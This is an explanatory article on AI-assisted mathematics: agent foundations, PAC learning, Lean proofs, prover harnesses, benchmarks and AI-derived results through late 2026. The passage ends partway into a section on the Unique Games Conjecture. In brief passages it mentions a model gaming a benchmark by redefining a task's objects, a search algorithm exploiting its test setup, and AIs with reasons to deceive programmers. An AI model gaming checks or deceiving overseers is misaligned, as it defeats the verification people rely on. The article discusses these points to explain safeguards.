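# AI assistance in the mathematics of agent foundations and learning theory

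## What are agent foundations, learning theory and proof assistants?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Its researchers look for mathematical definitions and theorems about how an agent, a system with beliefs and goals, ought to reason and act, and what follows for AI far more capable than people. Learning theory, an older and more settled field, is the mathematics of what one can learn from data, how much data that takes, and with what guarantees. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. People, and now AI models, write the statements and proofs in a formal language that the program can read.

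Between 2024 and 2026, language models, often paired with a proof assistant, moved from olympiad problems to famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers in alignment theory would like the same help. Whether they can get it depends on how closely their work resembles what AI has already done.

### Agent foundations

The name "agent foundations" dates from 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, had announced a technical agenda in December 2014. An update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) changed the main paper's title to one beginning with "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from a second agenda that MIRI was starting.

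Marcus Hutter's AIXI model specifies exactly what a perfect decision-maker would do if it had unlimited computing power but did not know which world it was in. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler worlds count for more, and a program that contradicts the observations so far is ruled out. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei presses buttons and sees pixels, and he never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. AIXI also has to be bigger than any world it considers, because all of those worlds are computable and AIXI is not.

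Real agents are more like Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it in her head. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda's main paper, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) addressed part of this problem by asking which environments contain a given algorithm and which of those count as simple. The question doesn't arise in AIXI's setting, where any program can be an environment, but an embedded agent needs an answer before it can start learning.

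Decisions raise a different difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. If we hold the copy's move fixed, defecting is better. But the copy's move can't stay fixed, because identical deterministic programs must make the same move. It is therefore unclear how to define the imaginary world in which this program cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein add harder cases: a copy written in another programming language, or an opponent whose move matches the program's only 98% of the time.

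Even a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill can go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the ten. For this agent the event A, "I take the five", has probability zero. The usual way to evaluate an action is to ask how probable an outcome B is given the action, and here that gives

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

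The agent cannot say what would have happened had it taken the five.

Another topic is how to form beliefs under limited computation. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one input chute and two output chutes, and inside it a complicated machine that sends a ball to one of the two. A person may know every gear of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows everything that follows from it. The same problem arises in deciding what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not yet settled. One approach treats the reasoner's beliefs as a probability distribution over complete, consistent logical theories. Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable starting distribution of this kind, and Sawin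 and Demski then proved that no computable process can approximate it. In much of the field, someone proposes a definition and a theorem then shows that nothing practical can satisfy it.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that agent foundations matters for safe AI because testing has limits. They cite a search algorithm that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more capable system would find stranger shortcuts, perhaps only after it had left the test environment. So they want a formal account of the problem the system is supposed to solve. They compare this with chess, where searching the whole tree of possible moves is infeasible in practice, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a program's rules of thumb without the idea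 of the tree.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a related case in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). A rough measure of what one wants tends to fail once something optimizes hard against it. Take an engineer who makes sure that the radio noise leaking from a device has zero correlation with the secret signals inside. A clever eavesdropper can still extract the secrets with more elaborate statistics. If the engineer instead makes the mutual information zero, meaning that the noise and the secrets are statistically independent, no amount of cleverness helps. Wentworth wants definitions as robust as that for goals, optimization and abstraction. (His work on abstraction led to the natural latent, a variable that explains the dependence between parts of a system and that one can recover from each part alone.)

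People often manage without the right definition. Wentworth concedes that working markets and unbreakable ciphers both came before the mathematics that explains them. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times along the way, and a misaligned AI might look fine until it was too late to try again. Researchers in the field also disagree about how much is missing. The essay *"We are confused about agency"* argues that statistics, economics and computer science already explain a good deal about agents, and that a single elegant theory of agents with limited computation may not exist. On this view, the remaining puzzles are narrower, such as corrigibility, or what it means for a system to reliably let others correct it.

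The 2014 agenda deliberately favored topics that people could not safely hand over to machines. For example, an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers cannot be trusted to design a system that prevents deception. Twelve years later, researchers want to hand over some of this work. Machine checking removes part of the worry, because readers of a checked proof do not have to trust whoever wrote it. It helps less with another risk the agenda describes, that of delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is.

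### Learning theory

Learning theory has had an agreed definition of its task since 1984, when Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The version here follows the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), which leaves out Valiant's requirement that the learner run fast.

Take a set of possible inputs and a class H of yes-or-no rules on them. An unknown distribution D produces inputs and an unknown rule f labels them. The basic version assumes that some rule in H gets every label right, an assumption called realizability. The learner sees m independent labeled examples and returns a rule h. The error L(h) is the probability that h mislabels a fresh input from D. Then H is PAC learnable if

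$$\exists A\;\exists m_H\;\forall \varepsilon,\delta\;\forall D\;\forall f:\quad m \ge m_H(\varepsilon,\delta)\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr\big[L(A(S)) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where S is the sample of m examples, ε and δ lie between 0 and 1, and f ranges over the labelings that fit the assumption. In words: there are one learner A and one sample-size function m_H such that, whatever accuracy and confidence one asks for, and whatever the distribution and the true rule, the learner succeeds with that many examples.

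The definition of learnability must fix the learner and the sample size before the distribution and the target rule. *The VC-dimension and point configurations in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2025) follows this order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, reverses it by requiring only that for every distribution and every target rule "there is an algorithm" that succeeds. Read literally, that makes every class learnable, because once the target is fixed, one can pick the algorithm that ignores the data and prints the target. The surrounding discussion makes it clear that the text means the standard notion, and a human reader will probably correct the slip without noticing it, but a proof assistant would take the sentence as written.

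Threshold rules on a line illustrate the definition. The rule h_a answers 1 if x < a and 0 otherwise, as when a cable holds any load below some unknown limit. The learner picks any threshold that fits the sample. Let a* be the true threshold, with an interval of probability ε on each side of it. If the sample contains a point from each interval, the learner's threshold must fall within these intervals, and its error is at most ε. The chance that m examples all miss a given interval is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that they miss at least one of the two is therefore at most 2e^(−εm), which is no more than δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, 74 examples are enough, however the loads are distributed.

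Whether a class can be learned depends on its VC dimension, not its size, which is why thresholds can be learned even though there are infinitely many of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they can't give 0 to the smaller of two points and 1 to the larger, because a threshold above the larger point is also above the smaller one. Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1, while intervals on the line have 2 and upright rectangles in the plane have 4. The number of parameters doesn't determine the VC dimension. For example, the rules that answer 1 exactly when sin(θx) is positive have one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

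For yes-or-no rules, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Finite dimension is necessary because a class with infinite VC dimension can, for every m, label some set of 2m points in every possible way. Seeing the labels of m of those points leaves the other labels open, so every learner does badly on some distribution. Sufficiency is harder to prove. With VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is at least a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε, and at most another constant times (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

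Realizability fails for Emmy because her world is too large to be among her hypotheses, and Demski and Garrabrant note that this ruins a number of theoretical guarantees. Learning theory also includes agnostic learning, which drops the realizability assumption and requires the learner only to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, but it still treats the learner as standing outside the data.

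### Proof assistants

Lean is the proof assistant behind most of the recent work with AI. Here is the fact about two points on a line, written in Lean with its proof missing:

```lean
theorem smaller_point (a c₁ c₂ : ℝ)
    (h₁ : c₁ ≤ c₂) (h₂ : c₂ < a) : c₁ < a := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three real numbers. The second gives two assumptions, h₁ and h₂, and then, after the colon, the claim that c₁ is less than a. The proof belongs after `by`. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal. *The Math Is Haunted*, a walk-through for beginners, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2 and then points out that this has shown nothing. `sorry` relies on a special axiom from which, as Lean's reference manual warns, one can prove anything. Lean prints a warning wherever `sorry` occurs, and as Kyle Miller explained on the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024),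 a user can also find out whether a theorem depends on an unfinished one. This makes the placeholder useful for planning, since one can lay out a long argument first and fill the gaps in any order.

To finish the theorem, one replaces the last line with

```lean
  exact lt_of_le_of_lt h₁ h₂
```

which applies a known lemma: if one number is at most a second, and the second is less than a third, then the first is less than the third. Lean turns the text into a complete formal proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it. A person, a search procedure or a language model may have written the proof, and it makes no difference to the kernel. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, tells users that they need to trust only this core, not him or his automation. Several independent kernels exist for anyone who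 wants a second opinion.

The kernel is stricter than a textbook. In their proof about thresholds, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David choose intervals with probability exactly ε. Such intervals may not exist if the distribution puts positive probability on a single point. The theorem is still true, because one can instead take the shortest closed interval whose probability is at least ε, but no kernel would accept the proof without this repair.

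The real numbers and the lemma in the example both come from Mathlib, Lean's main shared library. By de Moura's count in May 2026, it held more than 270,000 theorems in 2.2 million lines, from over 750 contributors. Its definitions matter as much as its theorems, because two people who state results about Mathlib's real numbers are talking about the same objects and can use each other's proofs. If someone changes a definition, Lean rechecks the library and finds the proofs that no longer work. Researchers in a field whose definitions aren't in the library have to write them before they can state their results in Lean.

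A placeholder can also stand in for a missing definition. One of de Moura's toy challenges has two gaps, a number called `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`. His solution sets `large` to 38, but a million would also have passed. The choice hardly matters in a toy problem, but it would matter if the gap were the definition of a corrigible agent. The kernel can confirm that a proposed definition meets the written conditions, but a useless definition may meet them too. According to Lean's reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended one.

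### Six steps of theoretical work

Theoretical work in any of these fields involves six steps: choosing a question, defining the terms, conjecturing an answer, proving it, checking the proof and interpreting the result. In learning theory, the question was what a machine can learn from examples, and Valiant's definition made it precise. The conjecture was that the learnable classes are exactly those with finite VC dimension, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected the two notions in a 1989 paper. Referees and readers checked the proof, which a proof assistant's kernel can now do. Interpreting the result still takes judgment, because the guarantee covers the worst possible distribution and real data may be much easier to learn from.

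People rarely take the steps in order. Researchers returned to the definition after Sawin and Demski proved that nobody could approximate an attractive distribution over logical theories. Wentworth's test of a definition also combines several steps at once. Researchers prove that anything satisfying the definition has the other properties people expect of the concept, and they look for the same thing in real systems.

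Learning theory and agent foundations differ most in how settled their definitions are. A person or AI new to learning theory can take definitions from the 1980s and go straight to conjectures and proofs. In agent foundations, researchers are often still looking for the definitions. Alex Altair, who works in the field, describes the work in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) as reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and adds that researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones".

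## How does a language model produce a proof that a computer can check?

A language model produces a checked proof by trial and error. It writes Lean code, and if Lean returns an error, the model uses the error message to try again. The software that runs this loop is usually called a harness. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness stores the files and a record of what has failed, and passes the relevant parts back each time. The harness stops when the kernel accepts a finished proof or the budget runs out. Stoskopf (2026) calls a model in such a loop an agent in the lecture slides *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*. This is a looser sense of the word than the one researchers in agent foundations try to define.

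### One small lemma

One of Stoskopf's examples is the fact that if x² + y² = 2, then xy is at most 1. On paper, the proof takes one line. The square (x − y)² is never negative, so 2xy ≤ x² + y² = 2. The model starts from the statement with its proof missing:

```lean
theorem product_bound (x y : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 2) :
    x * y ≤ 1 := by
  sorry
```

The harness can also show it the proof state, which lists the known facts and, after the symbol ⊢, the goal that remains:

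```
x y : ℝ
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 2
⊢ x * y ≤ 1
```

A model might first guess that Mathlib already contains the result:

```lean
  exact mul_le_one_of_sq_add_sq h
```

The name looks right, but Mathlib has no such lemma, and Lean reports an unknown identifier. Models often make this kind of mistake. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced undergraduate and graduate theorems, a common failure was to search many times for a theorem that did not exist.

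Next the model might try `linarith`, a tactic that handles linear inequalities. A tactic is a command that builds part of a proof automatically. Lean reports that `linarith` failed to find a contradiction. The tactic treats x², y² and xy as three unrelated quantities, so nothing in `h` limits the size of xy. This error is more useful than the first because it suggests that the proof needs a fact connecting xy with the squares.

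A search of Mathlib for facts about squares finds `sq_nonneg`, the lemma that a square is never negative. The model adds an intermediate step:

```lean
  have h₂ : 0 ≤ (x - y) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (x - y)
```

Lean accepts the line. The goal hasn't changed, but the proof state now lists `h₂` among the known facts. The model then writes `nlinarith`, a stronger tactic that can also handle products. The tactic expands the square, combines `h₂` with `h` and closes the goal. Lean passes the complete proof to the kernel, which accepts it.

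A model can also write a whole proof before running Lean. This makes it easy to try many proofs in parallel, but the model gets no feedback on a proof until it is complete. Working one tactic at a time gives feedback at every step but takes many more calls. It also produces a tree of partial proofs, since several tactics may be worth trying at each point. GPT-f, a 2020 prover from OpenAI, searched such a tree by first extending the branches that the model rated most probable. Agents in 2026 mix these approaches and choose when to search, plan or split a problem.

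The feedback makes a large difference. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave models theorems from advanced mathematics courses and other sources, each with a formal statement and an informal proof. On 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 when it had to answer in one go and 163 when it had tools and up to $200 to spend on each task. The model also got more computation in the second case, so another experiment is more informative. This experiment used 72 tasks and kept the loop and the budget but removed individual tools. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with every tool available. It still solved 44 without Loogle, a search engine for Mathlib, perhaps because it could search the library's files directly. Without any way to run Lean, it solved 4.

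Long proofs depend on this feedback most. Stoskopf calculates that if a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get through 50 steps only about 8% of the time.

### Training a prover with the checker as reward

Developers can also use the checker's verdict to train the model by reinforcement learning, without having to write correct proofs for it to learn from. This training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For theorem provers, the reward is typically a yes or no on the completed proof, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

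Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this method famous in 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is modeled on AlphaZero, the company's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. One network proposes proof steps, and a value network estimates how promising a partial proof is. AlphaProof attempts problems, the kernel checks the results, and AlphaProof trains on the successful proofs. It can then solve harder problems and train on those proofs too.

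This cycle needs a huge number of formal problems, and people had written very few. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind adapted its Gemini model to translate about a million problems, from middle school to olympiad level, into Lean. The main training set contained 80 million formal problems. Since AlphaProof finds its own proofs, the translator only had to supply statements. A mistranslated problem can still be a usable exercise, but it may also be trivial. Stoskopf considers statement quality the weak point of a similar process used for another prover, DeepSeek-Prover.

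AlphaProof could also train while trying to solve a hard problem, by collecting variants of it and running a new round of reinforcement learning on just that set. DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days of computation.

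A prover trained this way practices far more than any person could, and every successful proof in its training set has passed the kernel's check. But its knowledge of the library dates from its training. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released at the end of April 2025, still used a lemma name that had been deprecated in Mathlib in early March. The paper also notes that such training can leave a model unable to use outside tools or work with a person. These provers also start from a finished formal statement, so someone must already have written the definitions.

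### Giving a general model Lean tools

Breen and colleagues built Ax-Prover, which gives a general language model tools instead of training it further. The model plays three roles, each with its own instructions. An Orchestrator hands the unproved theorem to a Prover and relays any errors. The Prover outlines the argument in prose and turns each step into a Lean `have` statement that ends in the placeholder `sorry`. It then replaces the placeholders one at a time and runs Lean after each. Finally, a Verifier compiles the file again and rejects it if it contains an error or a remaining `sorry`. This last check is necessary because the Prover sometimes stops early or runs out of steps.

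The tools let the model search a current version of Mathlib, so it relies less on its memory of lemma names. They also work with definitions from outside Mathlib if the project's files contain them, so Ax-Prover needs no retraining for a new subject. In one case study, a cryptography researcher used it to check an alternative definition of a quantity from cipher design. The work took two days on a laptop and exposed a subtle gap in the informal argument.

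General models have since improved so much that a simple harness is often enough. ProofBench gives a model 100 formal statements to prove, without informal proofs. The model has a search tool, can run Lean, and gets at most 40 turns per problem. As of October 29, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had proved all 100, at an average cost of $0.56 per problem. AlephProver, a dedicated system for formal mathematics, had also proved all 100, at $9.35 each. The drawback of using a general model is that the user depends on the company that provides it and pays for every attempt, including failures.

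### Directing a coding agent

ProofBench and Ax-Prover start from a theorem already stated in Lean. In 2025 a researcher at Galois, a company that verifies software, wanted to formalize a whole theory and had found little use for provers trained on single theorems. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, proving is only one of five tasks in such a project, along with working out which concepts the theory needs, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into lemmas, and finding out why Lean rejects something. A problem found during one task can force changes in others. For example, while trying to prove that a function was associative, the researcher discovered that the chosen data type made the theorem false. Fixing this required switching to finite maps and rewriting several definitions and proofs.

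The researcher gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, a 2009 paper on programs that run several tasks at once. The agent wrote a plan, and the researcher acted as "project manager", telling it when to start the next stage and judging the results. Claude Code first stated each theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Later it wrote a proof, ran Lean's build command, read the errors and tried again. The resulting 2,535 lines covered about half the plan, and the researcher wrote almost none of them. The agent even made the switch to finite maps, under close supervision and on the second attempt.

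Still, the researcher thought that working by hand would have been faster. The agent often got stuck and kept trying much the same fix. In the rarer but most serious errors, it misunderstood a concept without causing a build error, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on them. Only someone who knew the theory could correct the result. More than 60% of the code consisted of definitions, whose meaning the kernel can't check.

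Agents have become much more capable since then, and projects have grown with them. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the AI company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean, which check a classification theorem whose original proof fills some 15,000 pages. Nobody can read that much code. Freer (2026), who develops instructions and tools for coding agents that write Lean, wants people to keep the important decisions in a form they can check. Freer judges a project partly by whether it preserves the intended statement and whether the person in charge can still understand the proof.

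### Proving in prose first

A model can also write an ordinary mathematical proof and translate it into Lean later or not at all. At the 2025 olympiad, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 of 42 points with proofs in plain language. It worked from the official problem statements and finished within the contest's four and a half hours. The year before, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28, but people had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took much longer.

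Prose is quicker because it doesn't depend on what the library contains. A writer can introduce a concept in a sentence and leave out routine steps. But no program checks the steps, so other people have to find the mistakes, as human graders did at the olympiad. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. Within weeks, three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error, which Lean would normally have caught.

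Writing a proof in prose first and formalizing it afterwards lets an agent explore freely and still have the result checked. The prose proof supplies the main idea, but the agent must still fill in every step the prose leaves out and build any concept the library lacks. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) tested agents on 771 theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version. Claude Code produced a translation judged correct in meaning for 41.9% of them, and for 79.8% when it used Ganesh's system as an add-on. Searching directly in Lean exposes bad steps from the first attempt, but it can't begin until someone has stated the problem formally. Direct search therefore suits a field with settled definitions, but while definitions are still changing, it may be better to argue in prose.

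### The lean-eval benchmark

ProofBench is now too easy to separate the best systems. The public benchmark lean-eval is a harder test of stand-alone theorems, and anyone can submit solutions. According to its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, problems should be hard but usually not open, and one should be able to state them mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus about a page of setup.

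On June 1, 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover ranked first on the lean-eval benchmark with 45 problems solved, including the theorem that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. By November 23, Axiom Prover was first with 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The benchmark had grown in the meantime, apparently from 112 problems to 304.

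According to lean-eval's documentation, *Lean Eval*, the person who sets a problem writes its statement in a trusted file that solvers may not edit. A program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly that statement. Both Lean's own checker and NanoDa, an independent one, must accept the proof, but it doesn't have to be readable. Arnal and colleagues use the same two tools, and explain that without such precautions a model could make a task trivial by redefining the mathematical objects in it.

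Participants run their own systems and submit the results, so the ranking is not a controlled comparison. It also puts Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, at a disadvantage, because the organizers usually dropped problems that Aristotle could solve in a single query.

Some lean-eval problems ask for definitions as well as proofs. One problem that Axiom Prover solved requires defining the Jacobian of a curve, an object from algebraic geometry, and proving several theorems about it. One of these theorems, the Jacobian's universal property, determines the object up to a change of labels, so a solver can't pass with a convenient but useless definition. Mathematicians could set this problem because they already knew which properties single out a Jacobian, whereas researchers looking for a definition of corrigibility have no comparable list.

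### From one theorem to a whole paper

A paper may contain dozens of definitions and lemmas that depend on one another, and most of them are missing from the library. AutoformBench partly reproduces this situation. Its 341 tasks come from 24 sources, and Arnal and colleagues chose theorems just beyond what Mathlib covers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 281, while 59 tasks went unsolved by all nine models tested.

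Most of the work in these tasks lay outside the theorem itself. In GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions, 94% of the proof code belonged to supporting lemmas and definitions, and 73% of the solutions introduced new definitions. The models' average success rate was 32.5% on tasks with several linked gaps and 66.4% on tasks with one. Difficulty depended much more on how much of the surrounding theory the model had to build than on the branch of mathematics.

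Formalizing a complete paper is harder still. In AutoformBench, experts had already written the target statements and every definition needed to state them, and other experts had reviewed the result. Someone who formalizes a new paper starts without these. An agent may prove ten lemmas before discovering that an early definition makes the main theorem false, as happened in the Galois project, and then has to revise everything that depends on that definition.

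The finished code also has to be useful to others. Stoskopf notes that a library might reject a correct proof because it duplicates an existing result, states its result at the wrong level of generality, or may break with the next release. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, oppose calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible, although they agree that AI has become very good at proving theorems both formally and informally. They expect that a careless effort would probably do lasting damage.

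AI is also reducing the shortage of formal definitions. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that in November 2026 the company released a 16-million-line Lean version of a standard reference on algebraic geometry, which other projects can import. Lean-eval allows solvers to use it, but mismatched library versions still prevented this when the rules were last updated. The agents worked from about 7,500 pages of text in which mathematicians had already settled the definitions.

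## Which open problems did mathematicians solve with AI from 2024 to 2026?

In July 2024 the best AI systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Until the spring of 2026 AI settled mostly minor open questions, but over the next six months or so mathematicians used it to solve a series of famous problems. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

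### From olympiad medals to Erdős problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both won gold at the 2025 olympiad. But olympiad problems are a special kind of problem. Their setters already know a solution and expect contestants to find one within hours. An open problem may turn out to be false, or its proof may need tools that nobody has built.

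The first open problems that AI helped solve in any number were conjectures by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand of them. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that the website erdosproblems.com, which tracks these conjectures, listed 1,179 in October 2025. They range from curiosities to central questions in number theory and combinatorics. Over the next few months, language models helped solve some of the minor ones.

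Mathematicians found most of these solutions unremarkable. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Nature that one of them, found by a GPT model, was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier ones. Terence Tao pointed out that this solution implicitly linked numbers and probability, even though the model had used the terms in which the problem was posed. Litt was puzzled that AI systems were not already making big discoveries, since they could draw on more mathematics than any person and work without rest.

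A challenge called First Proof offered a fairer test in February 2026, because its fixed list of questions and deadline let outsiders count the failures as well as the successes. Entrants had one week to get their models to solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Nobody solved all ten. AI-Radar reports that OpenAI solved five, with limited human supervision.

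### Counterexamples and ten new results

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs. In larger grids, suitably scaled, the number of pairs grows somewhat faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement makes it grow much faster than that, but the model showed that some do.

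Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The model used ideas from number theory (Xena, 2026, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*), a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Several mathematicians had checked the argument before the announcement, and others substantially improved the result within weeks.

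Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov have since disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, in a paper that OpenAI lists among the work inspired by its own disproof. The conjecture was that, for any large set of numbers, the count of different sums of pairs and the count of different products of pairs can't both be much smaller than the square of the set's size. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of two give 19 products but 55 sums.

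In July, AI produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and is largely unrelated to the Jacobian of a curve in the lean-eval problem. The conjecture stated that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. This determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). Any counterexample over the complex numbers must send two different points to the same place. Such a map is very hard to find, though algebra is enough to check a proposed one.

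More disproofs followed that month. The Algorithmic Bridge dates the disproof of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a 30-year-old claim about routing goods through a network, to July 23. The 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture was disproved a week later. It put a limit of (n − 1)² on the number of points where the electric forces from n point charges can cancel out.

On August 1 OpenAI published ten results, this time including more general proofs. They came from an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One result concerns the smallest number of points that guarantees a single-colored triangle when every line connecting two points is given one of k colors. With two colors, the number is six. The model proved that the number grows faster than any exponential in k, which settled another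 Erdős problem. Other results include new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and a proof that non-sofic groups, a kind of infinite group, exist.

People and the model wrote up the arguments together, and the model then formalized them in Lean. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, read this as up to $2,000 per problem. He also noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

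### Navier–Stokes and the October release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The same week, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth forever. Willison notes that it was one of seven problems that have carried a million-dollar prize since 2000.

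The 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6 covered 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the papers to an internal model and says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. The exceptions included the largest result in number theory.

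That result concerns the Riemann zeta function. The points where this function is zero determine how far the primes deviate from their average spacing. The nontrivial zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that these real parts are all exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at the edge of this strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no nontrivial zero has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

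The October result lowers the proven limit on the error in the standard formula for the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that allows an error of around 10¹⁴, while the number of primes is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, the limit would fall to around 10⁸, apart from smaller factors. The October result is therefore weak for any particular number, but mathematicians had not expected anyone to get so far without proving the whole hypothesis.

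The release covered most of mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, groups 73 of the papers into 40 families of results in theoretical computer science and another 50 into 37 families in combinatorics. One paper proves that five colors are not enough to color the plane if points one unit apart must have different colors. Another shows how to multiply n-digit whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, though the improvement in speed is tiny. A related algorithm for Fourier transforms broke a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use it soon.

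Another result settled Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The problem asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution. In 1970, mathematicians proved that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The question stayed open for fractions because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, which would have allowed the 1970 proof to carry over. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that the model's 62-page proof avoids needing such a definition. It relies instead on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it.

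### Unique Games and L = BPL

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, was among the most important open questions in theoretical computer science. It concerns systems of equations such as

$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p,$$

where each equation involves two unknowns and "mod p" means that only remainders after division by p matter. Each equation determines one unknown from the other. Take p = 7, with x₁ − x₂ = 3 and x₂ − x₃ = 5. If x₁ is 0, then x₂ must be 4 and x₃ must be 6. Whenever all the equations are compatible, one can solve the system by picking a value for one unknown and following the equations from there.

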